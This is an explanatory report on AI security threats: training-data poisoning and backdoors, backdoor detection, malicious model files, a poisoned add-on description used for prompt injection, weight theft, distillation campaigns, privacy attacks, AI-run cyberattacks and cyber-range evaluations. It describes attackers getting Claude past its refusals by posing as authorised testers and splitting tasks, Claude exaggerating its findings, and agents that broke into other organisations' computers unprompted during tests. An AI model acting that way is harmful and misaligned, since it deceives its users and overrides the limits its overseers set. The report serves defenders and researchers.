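Developers take much of the training text for language models from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

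Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set, and ran every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

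Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This is about as harmless as a backdoor can be, and they chose it because they could measure it during training without further tuning the model.

The team measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average −log *p* of a text's tokens. Training lowers this same average. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

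The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet both learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

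They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, though the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. In the other, they poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

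These experiments weaken the case that size protects a model, but they don't show that 250 web pages can sabotage a commercial product. The team pretrained no model with more than 13 billion weights. They also did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. A backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools in certain circumstances might need many more examples than one that produces noise. The team also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. Getting bad text onto the web may be easier, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

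Data poisoning favours the defender more than prompt injection does, because the attacker has to move first. A poisoner must commit to the documents before the developer trains the model, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Someone writing prompt injections can study a defence and adapt to it, as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests did. How much the developer gains from moving second depends on whether inspection can reveal a backdoor.

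### Searching a finished model for backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on this problem, called TrojAI, in 2020. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 23 January 2026). The programme concentrated on inspecting models after training, because many organisations, including the city, get their models from someone else and never see the training data. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models.

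One of the two methods the teams settled on is weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. A team collects many clean and backdoored models of the same kind, computes summary statistics for their weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is fast and works best on small models when such a reference collection exists. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

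Trigger inversion starts with a suspicious output and searches for an input that causes it. For the recruitment assistant, a detector would search for a short phrase that pushes the score to 95 on almost any CV. If one phrase does this for a hundred very different applicants, it may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, but it takes far more computing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, so a detector can test only a fraction of them and may miss the right one. It will also miss a trigger that is an abstract idea or depends on how a conversation develops.

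Detectors also flag models that nobody has sabotaged. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts that a model learns from its data without tampering, such as associating cows with grass. A recruitment model might similarly learn to overrate applicants who mention a particular sports club. An attacker can exploit this shortcut just like a planted one, and it is unfair to other applicants even if nobody exploits it. Detecting it is therefore useful, but the city can't tell from the detector's result whether an enemy or a careless supplier is to blame.

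Good results in the competition did not always carry over to slightly different backdoors. In one round on language models, four detectors separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was close to random guessing. The evidence is limited, because 12 models is a small sample and an earlier round with question-answering models showed only a small drop. Still, an attacker who can use a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, and may choose a weaker backdoor because it needs fewer poisoned examples.

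Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Further training or pruning can weaken it, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be sure a treated model is clean, and they call complete removal an unsolved problem. They describe the traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. The programme did not evaluate frontier models with more than about seven billion weights. Its advice to organisations relies heavily on established practice: sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs while it runs, and applying ordinary cybersecurity around it.

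### Downloaded models, datasets and add-ons

Few organisations train a model from scratch. The city's supplier may have downloaded an open model, tuned it on a purchased dataset, compressed it to run on cheaper hardware and connected it to the calendar with another company's add-on. Everyone who contributed a part could have corrupted the result.

Some of the danger is ordinary malware. Many models come in a Python format called pickle, which can carry commands that run when a user loads the file. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. A year later, people were still finding models there that exploited the same weakness. Attackers have also targeted the surrounding software. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software and called it torchtriton, the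 name of a genuine component of the AI framework PyTorch. In some configurations, the installer gave priority to the public index and fetched the malicious package, which collected user names and private files.

Conventional cybersecurity measures would stop most swapped or booby-trapped model files, if people used them. A cryptographic checksum is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A digital signature also shows who published the file. Smith and Ingram recommend both, along with using reputable sources, safe loading modes and tests in an isolated environment. They attribute part of the continuing problem to developers who care more about a model's performance than its security.

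Many software companies also keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of every component with its version and origin. For an AI system, the inventory would need to include the base model, the datasets, any later tuning and the add-ons. If researchers expose a malicious model, the city can then look up whether it uses that model. It can also use a checksum to confirm that the file on its server is the one the supplier tested.

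An inventory cannot guarantee how a model behaves. If a supplier unknowingly signs a poisoned model, the signature is still valid. Similarly, if a dataset of hundreds of millions of documents contains 250 bad ones when its checksum is computed, the checksum will still match. Buyers also have no easy way to check that the listed data produced the weights.

Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on smaller machines. Smith and Ingram cite attacks in which this rounding triggers the bad behaviour. A buyer who compresses a model after testing it is therefore using a different model from the one it tested, and needs to add the compressed file to the inventory and repeat the tests on it.

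Add-ons for agents need their text reviewed as well as their code. The city can review and restrict the code in a calendar connector like any other software. But the connector typically also has a plain-English description of what it does and when to use it, which the model reads along with the city's instructions. A dishonest publisher could add a line telling the assistant to attach applicants' details to every booking. This is prompt injection by the publisher, and a signature would only prove that the publisher wrote the line. Because the publisher can change the description in an update, the city should approve and record the exact text, not just the version number of the code.

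### Stealing the weights

Weight theft is closer to the problems security teams already know. The weights are stored on known machines, few employees need to handle them, and customers can use the model without having them. Developers can encrypt stored copies, require two people to approve an export, and limit how much data can leave the servers. The data limit is more useful for weights than for most other secrets, because a thief needs nearly all of a very large file.

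A developer can't recall stolen weights the way a bank can cancel stolen card numbers. The thief can run the model where nobody monitors the requests, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Encryption doesn't fully protect the weights, because chips normally process them in decrypted form while the model runs.

The research organisation RAND proposed a scale for this problem in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand:

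- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as national intelligence agencies.
- **Level 5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

Controls that defeat criminals may fail against an intelligence service that can recruit an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery.

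Protection against the strongest attackers was still largely a plan in 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), a team that included RAND researchers, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most to protect AI systems. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states ranked first. A tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth, behind confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip during processing. Engineers have yet to design the module. The team also argues that AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle.

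The same experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, which suggests that outsiders lack a settled way to confirm what level a company has reached. The rankings are based on the experts' opinions rather than on tests of any company's defences. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of the contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from more auditing.

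### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can obtain much of a model's value without access to its file. In model extraction, an outsider reconstructs a model from its responses to queries. The city's original scoring formula would have been easy to extract. Someone able to see the scores could submit a blank application, one with a single year of experience, and one with only the certificate. These would score 0, 2 and 5 respectively, revealing the formula. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2016 that applied related methods to machine-learning models.

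A large language model has far too many weights to recover in this way, so an imitator copies its behaviour by distillation. The imitator sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, then trains a "student" model on the answers as it would on human text. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

A thief who steals the weights gets the whole model and needs only the hardware to run it. A distiller gets an approximation, mainly of the abilities that the prompts covered, and must already have a fairly capable model and the computing power to train it. But the distiller doesn't have to break in. Access control checks whether a user may send queries, so it lets the distiller through, who has an account and may be paying for it.

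Using distillation also doesn't make someone an attacker. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that distillation is routine among AI companies. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The law and policy site Just Security reserves the term "adversarial" for campaigns that use fraudulent accounts and infrastructure for evading detection, and that deliberately circumvent defences. A developer therefore has to judge who is asking and why, and often can't do so from a single query.

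### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Most of the public numbers on hostile distillation come from Anthropic, which accused Chinese AI companies of it three times in 2026. It first did so in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it wrote to US senators about operators linked to Alibaba, a letter described in Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered distillation as one of seven kinds of abuse. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request to Anthropic's model Claude and its response.

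| Disclosure | Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
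| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap and should not be added together. The September report also names MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could send that many, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. It found synchronised timing, shared payment methods, and near-identical prompts sent tens of thousands of times. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly went through resellers, who replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' traffic.

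Alibaba's alleged operation peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the accounts all used one fixed prompt to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to attribute them to a single effort. Varying the wording could have made that attribution harder.

All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in the matter. It competes with the firms it accuses and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips. It attributes the February campaigns with "high confidence", based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

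Anthropic's claims have some official support. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's third disclosure, three US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Five of the six also appear on Anthropic's September list. However, the agencies' figure of "millions of interactions" is too vague to confirm Anthropic's totals, and their findings may draw partly on what the AI companies told them.

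*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a June article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic went on to accuse in September. Tian called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. The second point is correct, but it doesn't address the allegation of fraudulent accounts.

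The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the imitators gained. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* notes that the figures do not show that Chinese models are copies of Claude, and that some experts doubt distillation alone can explain how fast those models have improved. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without, but only the accused companies could run it.

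Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation, tightened identity checks on the kinds of account distillers exploit most often, and begun sharing technical indicators with other developers. These measures have not obviously stopped the practice. Its count of Moonshot's exchanges rose from 3.4 million in February to 23 million in September, though better detection could account for part of the increase. Stronger protection on a particular model may help more. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced Fable model, found its defences too difficult to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

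To detect distillation, developers have to monitor their customers. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In March it also began looking for signs such as Chinese time zones without telling users, and it withdrew that system after a researcher discovered it. Developers get little help from the law. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current US export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, which involves neither stolen servers nor smuggled chips.

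### Personal data inside a model

A model can also leak its training data. Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it was trained on, and it may reproduce an unusual passage that appears often enough. If the city fine-tunes its assistant on past applications, any user who types the opening of a former applicant's letter might get back the rest, including an address or a medical condition. This could happen even if the city has locked away the original records.

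An attacker can learn about the training data even when the model doesn't recite it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on, so the attacker compares its −log *p* for that record with its values for similar records from elsewhere. An unusually low value suggests that the record was in the training data. If the model was tuned only on rejected applicants, the record's presence would reveal that a particular person had applied and been rejected. Smith and Ingram also describe model inversion, which reconstructs the data themselves. In 2015 researchers used it to recover recognisable faces from a facial recognition model.

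Access controls on the original database do little against these attacks, because the attacker gets the information from the model's normal output. Deleting a record from the database does not remove its influence from the weights. The most reliable remedy is to leave personal details out of the training data, although a career history can identify an applicant even without a name.

Developers can also limit what a model learns from any one person. With differential privacy, the training program caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise. The basic guarantee covers any two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's record. For any set *S* of possible models, Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*]. With ε at 0.1, including someone's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. Unlike most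 defences in machine learning, differential privacy has a mathematical proof, but the noise usually makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy also doesn't protect a fact that appears in many people's records.

Distillation can spread personal data further. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 in ten days and showed its users Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Exame reports that, according to Anthropic, some exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals, large companies and people linked to governments. If the account is accurate, those users' requests reached a company they had not chosen to deal with and may then have been used to train another model.

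## Attackers who use AI

An organisation can avoid prompt injection, poisoned training data and stolen weights by not using AI, but it can't stop attackers from using AI. Even if a city's payroll server runs ordinary software with no language model, its threat model has to change, because it was based on the assumption that attackers were people with limited time.

### What an attempt costs

A criminal who wants money will attack a target when *p* × *V* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the payoff and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose the payroll records would bring a $20,000 ransom and an attempt works 2% of the time, so it is worth $400 on average. A specialist who spends 20 hours on it at $100 an hour loses money, because the attempt costs $2,000. An AI agent that does the same work for $50 of computing makes a profit on average, and its owner can run copies against a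 hundred cities in the same week. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

These figures are invented, and they leave out costs that AI does little to reduce, such as laundering the ransom and avoiding arrest. But they show how a small city can become worth attacking without any change in its defences. AI may also lower the skill an attacker needs, so that more people could carry out attacks. It may shorten attacks too, which would give defenders less time to react.

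### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying operation in which it estimated that its AI, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that it was doing authorised tests for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected.

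Some security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other teams use to confirm an intrusion. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group questioned why a model would serve attackers so reliably when it often refuses or misleads other users. The attackers relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, which had automated parts of an attack for years. Anthropic itself reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up passwords, so the attackers had to check its results.

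The percentage is the weakest part of the account, because a person who chooses the targets and approves each stage may do 10% of the work measured in keystrokes and still make every important decision. But Anthropic is no longer the only source for the general pattern, which several governments have since reported.

### A hacking agent that anyone can download

An agentic offensive framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools in the same kind of loop that connects the city's recruitment assistant to its calendar. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

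The best-known framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released on GitHub in the summer of 2026. He says he meant it for authorised testing, and he withdrew it in October after criminals and spies began using it, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with almost any. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI found attackers mostly chose inexpensive Chinese models from the DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no noticeable resistance when the attacker described the job as penetration testing. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

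The FBI's alert covers all four changes in the attacker's position. People with minimal expertise can run complex operations against several targets at once, and the cost can fall almost to zero. Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to pay for the search for more. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a South Korean case in which police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX.

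Most attempts probably still fail, but a low success rate can serve attackers well when a program can try every potential target. After a breach at the software company ConnectWise in October, attackers used ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 environments. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that were compromised, about 7%.

CISA also states that these frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. The UK's NCSC agrees, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. It has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but these attacks target familiar weaknesses and differ in their speed, persistence and low cost.

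Investigators often can't tell how much of an attack AI carried out. After an attack took British welfare and pension services offline in November 2026, the prime minister called it AI-enabled. He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted by itself, and Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Speed is weak evidence, since conventional scripts are fast too.

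### Measuring attacks on simulated networks

Controlled tests can show more precisely what a model does unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. The first, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to fully take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

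| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

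Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If every step had the same independent chance of success, finishing 32 steps in 30% of attempts would require 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing in 60% would require 98.4%. This is only a rough guide because real agents can retry and work around failures, but it helps explain why completion rates can jump between two versions of one model. More computing also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released over 18 months and finds that each tenfold increase in the computing used in an attempt adds a similar amount of progress, and that the gains had not levelled off.

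In the first two ranges, AISI gave the models access to a weakly defended network with no active defenders and did not penalize them for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### Zero Energy and what it left out

AISI then spent five months building a harder range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

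Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. AISI did not plant an attack route in it. The models began on a machine with network access but no login, and their only instruction was to obtain the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in many headlines is for the fastest run, which cost about $50 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's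 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The network had automated protection, but no security team monitored or responded to alerts. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside. Real companies make such mistakes too, but this one meant the test began further inside the network than AISI intended.

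AISI calls its results a floor on what the models can do, since better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them. That is reasonable for technical ability, but the models could succeed less often against a real company, whose staff may notice the intrusion and disconnect the machine. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence, but they are little evidence of the rate on other networks.

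The missing defenders would have tested evasion, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found almost no progress on it. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI tested different targets, so their results can both be right, but "hardened" clearly covers a wide range of defences.

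### How fast the length of attacks doubles

AISI also measures progress on narrower tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a single program. It assigns each task the time that a human expert would need, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to 45 at the first rate and 94 at the second.

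The estimated doubling time is less precise than its decimal place suggests. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on a single model, but the tasks are now too easy to measure the limits of newer models. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on the ranges. AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

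### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI grades its models' cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which determines what safeguards a model needs before release. It placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at "High". A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

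OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it assigned that level and limited the model's release. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers think their findings support a Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second definition of Critical, since the models received a goal and found their own strategy. It can't establish the first, which requires many real critical systems, because it simulates only one company.

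The rating describes what a model can do without its safeguards, which most attackers have to get past. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can avoid refusals by using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that open models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, now puts the gap at four to six months and expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Restricting Astra therefore gives defenders months to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities from open models.

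### A patching sum

A published fix helps attackers as well as customers. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what flaw was fixed, and build an exploit for machines that still run the old version. If an organisation patches after *P* days and attackers need *E* days to build the exploit, the organisation is exposed for *P* − *E* days, or not at all if *P* is smaller.

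If an organisation takes 30 days to patch a flaw and attackers need 20 days to exploit it, the organisation is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets attackers exploit the flaw in one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, even though the organisation patches no more slowly than before. If each day of exposure carries a 1% chance of a successful attack, the risk from this one flaw rises from about 10% to 25%. If easier attacks also double the number of attempts, and with it the daily risk, the total reaches 44%. Patching in two days would bring it down to 2%.

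The average time to exploitation was already shrinking before AI agents could conduct intrusions. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put it at 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and at five days for 2023. An organisation that patched every 30 days was therefore too slow regardless of AI. The FBI's 2026 figure of under three hours measures the time from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access. It is more relevant to monitoring than to patching, because a team that reviews its alerts each morning could miss the entire intrusion.

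Attackers exploit a zero-day flaw before a fix exists, so *E* is negative and faster patching cannot eliminate the exposure. If attackers start 10 days before the fix is released, an organisation that installs it 30 days after release is exposed for 40 days, and one that installs it immediately is still exposed for 10.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. When AISI tried several leading models on its own infrastructure, each found something worth patching. During OpenAI's internal tests, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was disclosing both to the software's maintainers. The hope behind early access is that defenders will fix such flaws before attackers have equally good models. How long they have is uncertain, but CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*,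 a strategy report from a Washington research institute, notes that by most assessments China either already has comparable models or is slightly less than a year from developing them.

After someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and release it. Much of the world's shared software depends on a few volunteers to do this work. If a project can handle 20 reports a month and AI raises the number it receives from 15 to 60, its backlog grows by 40 every month. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, welcomed a long list of genuine bugs that a researcher found with AI tools in 2025. But in January 2026 he ended the project's bug bounty, largely because worthless AI-written reports were taking up the team's time. A model that also proves each flaw and proposes a tested repair would help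 maintainers far more than one that only sends reports.

### Who gains

People who expect defenders to come out ahead point first to their better access. A software company can search its own source code before release and fix a flaw once for all its customers. Attackers have to find a way in from outside, and each fix leaves them with fewer. Defenders also benefit when attacks are noisy. The FBI observed that ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off alerts, and CISA recommends watching for these bursts.

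The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one opening, while a defender has to close them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the tool does best against supplier portals, old services, employee applications and connections to other companies. Defenders are unlikely to run an AI scanner on a server they have forgotten. Attackers can also accept more failures, because an exploit that crashes half its targets is still useful to them, while a patch that crashes half of a city's computers is a disaster.

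How quickly patches reach the machines that need them explains much of the disagreement. If AI helps a supplier fix four flaws a month instead of one, a customer that patches within hours becomes safer. But a customer that patches every 30 days, facing attackers who need a day to build each exploit, will have about four exploitable flaws open at any time instead of one. Haigh thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. For the next few years, then, attackers probably have the advantage over ordinary organisations, even if careful software companies are getting ahead of them.

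### What defenders have to do differently

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and in press reports of it, Haigh advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He recommends familiar measures: taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing vulnerabilities within hours, using passkeys, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups, and disconnecting old systems that can't be patched or monitored. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the necessary tools and standards already exist and that only the urgency is new. CISA's list is much the same, which strongly supports the view that established practice is mostly enough against this kind of attacker.

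The largest change for the city is to plan for an intruder who is already inside. It can segment its network so that someone who breaks into the jobs portal can't reach the payroll server from there. It can also send its logs to a separate system, where the intruder can't erase them. CISA also recommends naming in advance the people who may carry out approved and rehearsed containment steps, such as disconnecting a server. If an intrusion takes three hours, the city has little time to find out who has the authority to switch off payroll.

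Each of these measures has a drawback. Patching within hours leaves little time for testing, and a faulty update can keep salaries from being paid, just as an attack can. A small city has nobody watching its alerts overnight, so it will have to pay for a monitoring service, let software isolate machines automatically and accept some false alarms, or keep fewer systems online.

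## AI agents that exceed their authority

Conventional security practice covers dishonest employees, but not authorised software that acts on its own initiative. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests set by their developers. No outsider had told them to, and the developers had not wanted it.

A threat model now has to include the agent itself as a possible adversary. In the city's recruitment system, the assistant has a valid login and works inside the trust boundary. A team that worries only about applicants, criminals and dishonest staff will consider who might attack the assistant but overlook what it might do with its own access.

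AI systems have long caused harm without an attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, some of which involved no attacker. Its examples of unintentional failure include discrimination, user error and data that no longer match what a model learned. By contrast, an agent with command-line access can accidentally cause an incident that looks to the victim just like a deliberate intrusion.

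### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take a significant, uninstructed action that undermines a limit on their task or a measure that keeps humans in charge. The operator may have stated the limit or only implied it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

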